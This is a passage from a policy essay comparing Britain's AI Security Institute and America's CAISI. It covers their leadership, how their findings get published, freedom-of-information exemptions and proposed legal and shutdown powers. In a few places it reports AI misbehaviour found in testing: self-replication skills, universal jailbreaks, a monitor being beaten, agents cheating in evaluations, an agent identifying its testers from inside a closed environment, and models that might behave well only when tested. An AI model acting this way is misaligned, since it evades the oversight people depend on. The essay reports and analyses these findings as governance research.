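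Eric Hartford, a software developer, went further and called the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science" (Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*). He argued that there was no evidence that the models contained backdoors or spyware or stole data. NIST's summary reports none either. In CAISI's simulation, the stolen passwords went to an attacker who had hijacked the agent. This shows a weakness in the model, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek was spying on anyone. A reader who saw only Lutnick's warning could easily have missed that distinction.

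But Hartford's claim that the government wanted to sabotage open research doesn't fit the evaluations very well. One of the American models in the first comparison, gpt-oss, is itself open-weight. The later reports also include results that a propagandist would have left out. In the first evaluation, an American model beat DeepSeek on cost, but in the May 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek was cheaper on most benchmarks. NIST published that result without a quotation from Lutnick. Politics clearly determined which country's models CAISI examined and how the Commerce Secretary described the first results, but there is much less evidence that it changed the numbers.

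### Leaders, agreements and money in 2026

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Khanna wrote in his letter that many people believe this. If this explanation is right, the White House cared more about his former employer than about the skills that got him the job.

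His replacement, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. When Fall resigned in July, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the institute, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Raman still held both jobs in November.

Testing expanded during Fall's short time in charge. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted in May that CAISI had kept evaluating models, though observers had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI. CAISI had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered testing before and after release. It had also renegotiated earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported.

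The Commerce Department then removed the section about the new agreements from its website without explaining why, according to Transformer. The removal makes it harder for outsiders to know what the companies had agreed to, but it didn't cancel the agreements, and the companies may well have continued sharing models.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

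### CAISI among the security agencies

The remit Lutnick set in 2025 limited CAISI to leading unclassified evaluations. The June 2026 executive order assigned a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to Budd, the NSA's director would also decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

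The government has good reason to involve the NSA, which knows about software flaws and foreign hacking operations that CAISI's scientists can't discuss with a company. Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, because developers trusted NIST's experts and outside researchers could build on CAISI's published findings. He addressed his letter to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, with a copy to Lutnick, who oversees CAISI.

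These officials also competed with each other. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the strongest models and how much the public would see. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Cairncross's office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI, so it had influence over testing in Britain as well as in Washington.

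On 5 October the White House announced that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would take over its AI portfolio. He leads a new task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. It could recommend a larger role for CAISI, but Clayton may be inclined to give the work to the intelligence agencies he already oversees.

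The November reports that CAISI's staff now answer to the White House come from two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. They described an informal arrangement, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions about it. Critics worried that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the centre more attention and money. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office was at least public, so MPs know which minister to question.

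CAISI was renamed a second time after Trump's September order on terminology, and the change seems to have had nothing to do with its work. On the centre's renamed web page, NIST lists almost exactly the tasks that Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that in November, during a nationwide halt to air travel, the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter for saying "AI".

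### The British and American changes compared

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | February 2025 | June 2025, and again in autumn 2026 |
| Dropped | Bias | "Safety" from the name; safety and fairness from the agreement with research partners, according to Wired |
| Added | Criminal misuse, and work with the defence laboratory | Chinese models, competition between countries, opposition to foreign regulation, and "ideological bias" |
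| Continued | Tests of cyber, chemical and biological abilities; loss of control; effects on society | Tests of cyber and biological risks and of safeguards; guidance for evaluators |
| Leadership since the first renaming | One director promoted, an interim director, then de Zoete | Burns for four days, Fall for about three months, then an acting head |
| Money | £240 million in 2025, with another £120 million promised in 2026 | $10 million a year |

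Both governments dropped fairness, in its usual sense, from what they asked their institutes to do, and kept the tests that matter most to national security. AISI's scientists had more freedom after that, and published research on political persuasion and loss of control. Lutnick's additions mostly serve American advantage. Measuring a Chinese model's popularity, for example, does not show whether the next American model is dangerous.

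CAISI's scientists still do some safety research and have published on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. NIST's recent news lists guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during training and testing, a subject close to loss of control. The centre is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much a model helps someone do a task they couldn't otherwise manage.

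The budget may limit this work more than the remit does. CAISI had about $10 million in 2024, before its remit included tracking Chinese AI or arguing against foreign regulation, and it has about the same now. AISI could take on criminal misuse without giving up much, because its funding let it hire more people. CAISI's scientists have less time for other work when they take on new tasks such as comparing DeepSeek's prices.

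## Who decides what is published

AISI wrote its own rule for publishing results. In February 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results and would hold back proprietary, sensitive or national security information (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It didn't explain who selects the results. Three months earlier, the UK government had promised "publicly accountable evaluations" and an institute that would make its work available to the world.

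The two statements are compatible if AISI selects fairly. Outsiders can't check, because AISI doesn't list what it leaves out.

### From a test to a public page

AISI has not published a procedure for clearing a report, so the table is a reconstruction from its public statements and the ordinary rules for civil servants. A report may skip a step or go through several at once.

| Step | Who can probably delay or cut text | What is not public |
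|---|---|---|
| Internal report | AISI's researchers and directors | The reports themselves, and how many there are |
| Developer's review | The developer, at least to protect its secrets | The terms on which it hands over a model |
| Security review | AISI and the security agencies | Who has the last word, and the criteria |
| Departmental clearance | Cabinet Office officials and ministers | Whether they have ever stopped or changed a report |
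| Release | AISI, the Cabinet Office or the developer | Why a report appears on a particular day |

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has been more open than AISI about developers' review of its work. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. AISI also receives sensitive information, so developers probably have some right to review its reports. Nobody outside AISI and the developers knows whether they can block a whole report or only ask AISI to remove a secret.

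Redactions can change the impression a report gives. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to the Prime Minister on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne didn't name the evaluator but probably meant METR, which had reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October. METR told readers that examples missing from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

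Some of AISI's findings reach the public through the developer. For example, OpenAI's system card reported the jailbreaks AISI found in GPT-5.6. OpenAI included these findings, but it chose the wording and could have disclosed less.

Government has the last check on what AISI publishes. The institute's staff are civil servants, and the Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, so AISI's directors couldn't publish a report without approval if ministers objected. No public evidence shows that ministers have blocked a report this way.

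Parliament also gets much of its information about AISI from ministers. In February 2025 Kyle promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* to keep both Houses up to date on the institute's work. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), which had asked in July to meet AISI directly, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that nobody had confirmed the request until that week. AISI was changing both its department and its director that summer, so disorganisation is at least as likely a reason for the delay as avoidance.

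The Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI, as AJ Bell noted. AISI doesn't routinely announce when it could not run a test, although that is also a kind of finding.

### Good reasons to withhold, and how they can hide embarrassment

A full report on a jailbreak would teach people to use it. For GPT-5.5, AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak but didn't give the method. Danger to the public justifies leaving out the method, and sometimes waiting for a repair before publishing, but it rarely justifies hiding that the safeguards failed. A developer could still argue that even a vague warning attracts attackers, or keep asking for more time to finish the repair.

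Companies also have real trade secrets. AISI read the exact wording of the rules that OpenAI's monitoring program applied to GPT-5.6, which would interest both rivals and attackers. But publishing the number of times AISI beat the monitor wouldn't help anyone copy the product, though it might drive away customers. If "commercially sensitive" included everything that could reduce sales, every bad result would qualify.

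Of the reasons for withholding a result, national security is the hardest for an outsider to assess. Officials may know that a model's advice on a pathogen is correct only because of classified research, so even publishing a score could reveal something about that research. Most people with the clearance to judge whether it would work for the government, which the result might embarrass.

AISI also keeps details of its methods confidential so that developers can't manipulate the results. This prevents outsiders from checking the work, as with CAISI's private software test. AISI has published the software framework it uses to run evaluations, as its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions. This reduces the problem, but the framework doesn't include the secret questions.

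In most of these cases AISI could remove the sensitive detail and keep the conclusion, so a report that omits the conclusion as well deserves more suspicion.

### Freedom of information

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a British public authority for information it holds, and the authority normally has 20 working days to answer. The Cabinet Office now answers these requests for AISI, as DSIT did before the move.

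The Act has many exemptions. These are the ones most likely to apply to AISI:

| Section | What it protects | Must officials weigh the public interest? | AISI material it might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22A | Continuing research intended for publication | Yes | Tests still under way |
| 23 | Information from or about the security agencies | No | Joint work with GCHQ |
| 24 | National security | Yes | Weapons and cyber results |
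| 27 | International relations | Yes | Joint tests with CAISI |
| 35 | The making of government policy | Yes | Advice to ministers |
| 36 | Frank advice and the conduct of public affairs | Yes | Internal arguments about a finding |
| 41 | Information received in confidence | Not separately, but the law of confidence has its own public interest defence | Technical details from developers |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes | Safeguard designs, and perhaps damaging results |

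Section 41 covers only information that the authority obtained from someone else. It would protect a developer's description of its safeguards. But AISI produced the success rates itself, so the department would probably need another exemption to withhold them.

Section 36 applies only if a "qualified person" reasonably believes that disclosure would do harm. In a government department, that person is a minister. A minister could therefore help withhold a report that embarrassed them, subject to a public interest test. Someone whose request fails can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure, and either side can then appeal to a tribunal. This process is a proper check, but it can take many months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

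No freedom of information request is publicly known to have produced an unpublished AISI evaluation. In the best-known successful request to AISI's former department, the magazine New Scientist obtained records in March 2025 of Peter Kyle's use of ChatGPT as Technology Secretary. This showed that the department could release surprising material, although releasing a minister's chatbot history raises far fewer problems than releasing a test of an unreleased model.

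### Named models and pooled results

AISI published its first test results in May 2024 without naming the models, labelling them red, purple, green, blue and yellow instead. According to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), the models came from "major labs", but nobody outside knew which ones or whether AISI had the latest versions. The results could inform a general debate about AI, but they couldn't help a customer choose a safer product or a journalist question the right company.

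In late 2024, the joint British and American reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 named the models, a change from earlier practice. AISI's 2026 evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 name the models in their titles.

The December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report returned to pooled results. The AI Security Institute called it its first public analysis of trends in the testing it had done since November 2023. In *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the technology industry's trade association, techUK, describes the results as aggregated to show high-level trends.

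The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a test called RepliBench to measure the separate skills a model would need to self-replicate, or copy itself onto other computers. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were strongest at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. AISI warned that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or would try to.

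Computer Weekly reported that safeguards had improved over several generations of models. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, although every system remained vulnerable.

The report also found that protection varied a lot between developers. This is probably its most useful finding for a business choosing a model, but pooling the results makes it much harder to use.

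There is a case for pooling results across models, because small differences between them may be chance and a league table could make companies less willing to share early versions. The AI Security Institute attributed developers' continued cooperation to the rigour of its tests, but I'd guess that discretion helps too. The case is somewhat weaker now that the institute has published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra by name, in September 2026, and OpenAI still gave the institute the next version before release in November.

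Ministers also add their own framing. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents AISI's work alongside the government's wider policy of letting regulators respond flexibly and avoiding "rigid, one‑size‑fits‑all rules". AISI's measurements don't show whether flexible regulation works better, though a reader of the factsheet could easily think they support it.

AISI does publish findings that embarrass it, which suggests that its image is not its main concern. In April 2026 it reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw, running in a supposedly closed environment on the institute's platform, had identified the organisation testing it, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the research.

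Ministers can also steer AISI away from a subject before there are any findings to withhold. The February 2024 statement that contains AISI's publication rule also describes a test for bias in careers advice. When told that a teenager liked French and history, a model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. AISI wrote that it would expand this kind of work. A year later, ministers announced that AISI would not focus on bias.

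### The letter of 29 November 2026

Ministers are quick to use findings that support what they want to do. In their April warning to businesses, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model (Wiggin, *Government publishes open letter to businesses*). AISI had already published that evaluation. In November the Prime Minister went further and released advice AISI had sent him.

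The four-page letter from AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, was dated Sunday 29 November. On the Monday afternoon, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees, that the letter had arrived the day before and that he would make it public. His office announced at 3.14pm that he had asked AISI to publish it, and put it on the government's website ten minutes later. AISI posted it on its own site the same day. That evening, the Prime Minister's Office also released his two-page follow-up, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

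The directors reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement.

They also gave figures from AISI's cyber tests, in which the length of task that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Shortening the doubling time from eight months to five raises the growth in task length over a year from a factor of about 2.8 to more than 5.

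The main safety finding was that current techniques have "significant limitations". The directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", The Straits Times reported.

This claim is about missing evidence and doesn't predict that the techniques will fail. Developers can test their safeguards and monitoring on today's models, but a more capable model might evade a monitor that today's models can't, or behave well only when it recognises a test. Success now is therefore weak evidence that the techniques will work later. Burnham also quoted to MPs the directors' conclusion that AI could outpace human control, but the directors were highly uncertain about it.

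A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times attributed to the directors' letter the statement that AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript shows that Burnham said this himself, after reading out the passage about uncertainty. The directors' wording was more cautious. If he had described the letter without publishing it, nobody outside government could have noticed the difference.

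### What it means that the Prime Minister wanted it published

AISI's directors could tell Burnham that nobody had good evidence that current safety methods would be enough. To his credit, he let the public read this, when a more nervous Prime Minister might have preferred a vague statement. He also read out the uncertain parts, which a politician looking only for a dramatic headline would have skipped.

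But the letter suited him, because he was about to call for an international agreement on AI and needed an authoritative reason to act now. An attack the previous week had also forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The public record doesn't show whether his office asked the directors to write the letter, or whether they knew he would publish it. If they knew, it was closer to a public statement than to private advice, and they may have softened or sharpened it for the public.

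It also mainly criticises the companies' methods. A better test of AISI's freedom would be a letter that embarrassed ministers, such as one warning that a developer had ignored a serious finding while the government was negotiating an investment with it. Burnham could lawfully have kept such a letter private, and a department could have used sections 35 and 36 to resist a request for it. The directors could have protested inside government or resigned, but the Civil Service Code would still have barred them from publishing it.

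The letter is good evidence that frank advice reached the top of government, but much weaker evidence that the public would see such advice if the Prime Minister disliked it.

The publicity had quick effects. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that on 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks. Advice this prompt can help people prepare, and they lose that help when a warning is kept private.

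### The American study that never came out

Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, had finished a study of AI security near the end of Biden's presidency and never released it. In October 2024, dozens of researchers had spent two days at a conference in Virginia attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model and a tool for making talking avatars. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as leaking personal data or producing misinformation. They also found that parts of NIST's guidance on AI risks were hard to apply.

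Wired's sources said that this was one of several NIST papers on AI held back for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One source said that getting papers out had become very difficult "even under Biden".

If that is right, the new administration did not need to ban anything, because officials guessed what their next bosses would dislike. That kind of suppression leaves no order for a journalist or a court to find. The account relies partly on anonymous sources, and agencies sometimes drop reports because they are poor or out of date. But a study that had found problems in the government's guidance would have been useful to whoever revised it next.

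The second case concerns the rules for testing. The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to release information on its framework for early government access to frontier models. Some secrecy makes sense, because a hostile government might learn what American agencies can detect if, for example, the framework's classified threshold were published. It's harder to see how an adversary would benefit from knowing who makes the decision, how long a review takes, or how a company can object.

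CAISI has meanwhile published detailed reports on Chinese models, including how it tests DeepSeek, but the US government has published very little about how it decides when an American company may release its next model.

### Bodies that have to publish

Britain already has a way to stop ministers from choosing when bad news appears. Official statistics, such as unemployment figures, come out under a Code of Practice backed by a 2007 Act. Departments announce the release date in advance, and a senior statistician decides the content and timing without ministers having a say. Ministers and officials who get the figures early normally see them no more than 24 hours ahead, and the Office for National Statistics ended early access to its own figures in 2017. The UK Statistics Authority, which enforces the code, also publicly corrects politicians who misuse statistics.

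Burnham had AISI's letter for about a day before it was published, roughly as long as the statistics rules would have allowed. But those rules would not have let him decide whether it was published.

AISI couldn't copy the system exactly. Unemployment figures come out every month, but a developer can change a model's launch date overnight and may need to fix a jailbreak before AISI publishes its results. AISI could still promise to publish within a fixed time after a model's release. Government social researchers already have a similar rule, under which they are expected to publish within 12 weeks of agreeing a final report. AISI has not said publicly that its model tests follow this rule.

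Air accident investigators have a legal duty to publish, and their drafts go through something like the developer's review. Under international rules, the countries involved, including the one where the aircraft was made, normally get 60 days to comment on a draft, and the manufacturer can send its objections through them. The investigators must consider the comments or attach them to the report, but no commenter can veto it. A similar process would work fairly well for AI developers, who could correct errors and point out secrets without controlling the conclusion, though it would be slow for a model that may be out of date in six months.

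### What outsiders can't count

By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models but had published named results for far fewer. Many tests may have found nothing new or covered versions that the developer never released, and the Trends Report used some of the results without naming the models. AISI could also have withheld its worst findings, and the gap alone doesn't show whether it did.

AISI has criticised OpenAI and Anthropic by name in its published reports. This is evidence of its independence from the companies, and it makes a general policy of protecting them unlikely. But one or two reports could still be missing, and they might be the ones that mattered most.

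The American study became known because dozens of outside researchers had taken part and some of them talked about it. An AISI test of an unreleased model may involve only a company and a small team of civil servants, all with a duty or a reason to keep quiet.

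## Proposals for legal powers and independence

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won the election that July, but by December 2026 it had not introduced an AI bill. It had instead proposed new AI powers in a cyber security bill that was close to becoming law.

### Why there is still no AI bill

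Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* summarises a report that the Commons science committee published in May 2024, just before the election. The committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if existing regulators could not cope with AI. It also wanted ministers to name any developer that had refused AISI early access to a model, which they could have done without a new law.

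The Labour government replied in January 2025. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing (Radmore, *Government responds on governance of AI*).

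Neither the rules nor the statutory footing followed. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, wanted a larger bill that would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work, which would delay it by at least a year. Kyle changed jobs in September 2025, and his former department ceased to exist in July 2026. In a Lords debate in June 2026, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer was still asking for AI principles to be set in statute, and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

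Some ministers also doubted that a law would work. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit AI. For example, a detailed Act written in 2023 could easily have missed AI agents. But that is mainly a reason to pass a short Act that leaves the details to a regulator.

Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In a letter dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A month later, the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

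### The ten gaps MPs found

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest parliamentary case for new powers. It began with a hearing on 13 October 2026, where former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how MPs then put this evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned AISI and senior officials.

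The committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks later and published it on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs, so the criticism came largely from the government's own side. The table lists the ten gaps the committee identified alongside the British position at the time.

| Gap | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Developers set their own thresholds |
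| Legal powers of access to models | AISI relies on agreements |
| Independent verification of safety claims | AISI checks some claims, if the developer cooperates |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | No rules specific to frontier AI |
| Evidence of safety before release | Developers have no duty to produce it |
| Compulsory incident reporting | No general duty on AI developers |
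| Power to restrict or halt deployment | No power designed for frontier models |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as open weights | No rules specific to frontier AI |
| Liability and redress | General law on contracts, negligence and products |
| Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law |

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to close all ten gaps. The four that matter most for a body like AISI are access, verification, incident reporting and the power to stop. These depend on each other, because a public body can't verify a safety claim without access to the model, and it won't know when to use a power to stop if companies don't have to report incidents.

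The committee doesn't think targeted rules will be enough by themselves, so it also suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm could apply most broadly. British employers already have a duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, even from dangers that regulations don't list. A similar duty on AI developers would partly avoid the problem Narayan sees with static rules, although courts might take years to decide what it required.

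The Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their models, even though those organisations often can't see or fix the risk. The committee also found that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

The business committee gives two reasons that support keeping a regulator separate from AISI. It attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants the government to protect both. It also wants the government, informed by scientists, to decide which risks are acceptable. If AISI became the regulator, its scientists would have to make many of those decisions, and companies might become more careful about what they told AISI.

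### The government's answer so far

Governments normally reply to a committee within two months, so a formal response is due by mid-January 2027. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, responded informally on BBC television on 6 December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. He argued that a British law could restrict access to technology developed overseas, since frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

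The Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites these figures as a warning about regulation.

The figures can also be read the other way. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%, and even if the AI Act explained the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would account for only four releases in a hundred. Reynolds could reply that a compulsory test before release would cause more delay than the AI Act has, and that companies would more readily give up a market of Britain's size than one as large as the EU's. He may be right, but the figures don't suggest that developers abandon a rich market as soon as they are regulated there.

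His position is also hard to reconcile with what his colleagues were doing. On 12 October, Narayan had promised in the Cabinet Office announcement of new AI defences that "we will legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government tabled a clause that, on Smith's account, would let it use national law to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world.

### The October clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, updates Britain's 2018 rules on the security of essential services such as energy, water and hospitals. It extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. It also lets regulators designate "critical suppliers", whose failure could disrupt an essential service.

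Organisations covered by the bill would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would have to report some security breaches even if no service had yet failed. Both the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre would receive the reports.

Narayan (2026) wrote in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their technology, and would consider how the bill could better protect essential services. The Cabinet Office added that it would look at loss of control and at how organisations could report near misses.

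The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry. Ministers make this kind of legislation under an Act, and Parliament can normally accept or reject it but not amend it.

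Smith, who opposes the clause, describes much wider powers that would let the government inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and sanction those that refused. The two accounts are compatible, because ministers can take a broad power for a narrow stated purpose. How much the clause matters will therefore depend on the regulations and on how far a later government wants to extend them.

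The clause would reach foreign developers through their British customers. Smith writes that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The same could apply if the company used something built on an open-weight model. The open-weight case is odd because the developer may not know that the energy company exists. The developer also can't change the company's copy of the model, so inspecting the developer might help explain a fault but wouldn't fix it.

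The main weakness for AISI is that the customer route gives no obvious right to test a model still in the developer's laboratory, because that model has no customers yet. A developer whose earlier models already support British power stations or hospitals might be in scope as a company, and ministers could then try to use the power on its next model too. A court might have to decide whether the power covers that model.

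Smith describes the powers as belonging to ministers. AISI would be the natural body to run the tests, but neither Smith nor the government's announcements give it its own legal powers. Elsewhere the bill relies mostly on existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner for digital services. The bill also lets ministers give directions to protect national security. In the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), the cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, proposed describing these as directions "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". If an AI developer became a critical supplier, ministers could probably direct it too, and this might be the strongest of these powers.

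Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair. The government tabled the clause at the last stage for major amendments and expected peers to debate it a week later. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December. At this stage the two Houses exchange amendments until they agree on a text, so MPs had little room to rewrite a new power over AI companies.

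### A British off switch

Backbenchers had wanted a more drastic power in the same bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed that regulations could let a minister, in an AI emergency, "direct the shutdown of" data centres or of AI systems they use or deploy. Sobel, a Labour MP, called these "last-resort powers". Peers were making a similar request in September, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

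A switch like this would be useful if a dangerous agent were running on computers in Britain, but it would not stop the same agent on a server in Virginia, where most of the models Britons use are likely to run. Using it could also do harm, because a data centre that hosts a rogue agent may also host a hospital's records. A minister would have to decide within hours, probably on AISI's advice, and the amendment gives AISI no right to the information it would need to give that advice.

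### Bills in the US Congress

American legislators have tried to establish their own institute in law. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to create a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" within NIST. A Senate committee had approved a bill with a similar aim that July. Neither bill got a floor vote, and both lapsed in January 2025. Five months later Howard Lutnick was able to rename the institute and rewrite its tasks in a press statement.

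Either bill would have made that harder, because a Commerce Secretary can't drop a task that Congress has written into law. But both left cooperation with companies voluntary, so neither would have given the institute more power over developers.

In September 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Senate. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Developers would have to provide code, training data and model weights on request. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

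The largest developers could afford a fine of $365 million a year, so the ban on deployment matters more. The senators chose the Energy Department over CAISI, perhaps because the department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and their staff already work with secret information. The bill, which has not become law, would leave CAISI's scientists outside the country's main testing programme.

The best-known American shutdown proposal is SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of how people used them. The company would have built and controlled the switch. Sobel's version gives the decision to a minister, which is better if the company won't act but worse if the minister doesn't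 understand the system.

### Leaving AISI as it is

The other option is to pass no new law. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as keeping a delicate balance between maintaining Britain's contact with the developers and responding to growing calls for regulation. So far it has managed this fairly well, and most developers still share their models early. Their engineers can speak openly because nothing they tell AISI leads directly to a fine.

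Developers' goodwill is least reliable when the stakes are highest. A developer has little to lose by sharing a model that it expects to do well in testing. If it suspects that AISI will find a serious problem a week before an expensive launch, it has a reason to send the model late or not at all.

Ministers could reduce that temptation without legislation by adopting the 2024 committee's idea of publishing the name of every developer that refused a test, with the developer's reasons. Companies that sell to banks and governments would dislike being on such a list. Publication would work less well on a company whose customers didn't care, or one that could blame the White House for its refusal.

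### Giving AISI a statute and a right of access

The government's promise of January 2025 suggests a modest reform. Parliament would establish AISI by Act and list its duties. AISI could demand a model, the company's own test results and enough time to use them, but it would still have no say over the model's release.

Britain's National Audit Office works in roughly this way, though it examines the government and not companies. It has a legal right to see departments' documents. It can't order a department to do anything, but it publishes what it finds, and departments take its reports seriously because MPs question the officials responsible. Its head serves a single ten-year term, and a commission of MPs, not the Treasury, scrutinises its budget.

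The main objection to this design is that AISI would also need someone to follow up its reports. A right of access would not have changed the launch of GPT-5.6, for example, because OpenAI had already let AISI test it. Supporters can answer that publishing AISI's findings and requiring the company to reply would make a reckless launch harder to defend in court or to customers. That is probably true of a reckless launch, but less so when the company has a respectable argument for going ahead.

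Compulsion could also make access worse. A company that has to provide a model could provide only what the Act describes, without the engineers who explain how its monitoring works. Parliament could avoid this by making the legal right a minimum and leaving AISI's voluntary agreements in place for further access. Most developers would have reason to keep these agreements, since AISI finds faults that they want to fix.

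Parliament would also have to decide what the list of duties should cover. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. A narrow list would soon be out of date, while a very broad one would let a minister shift AISI's attention without amending it. Parliament could let ministers add a subject by regulations, but require a new Act to remove one.

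### Making AISI the regulator

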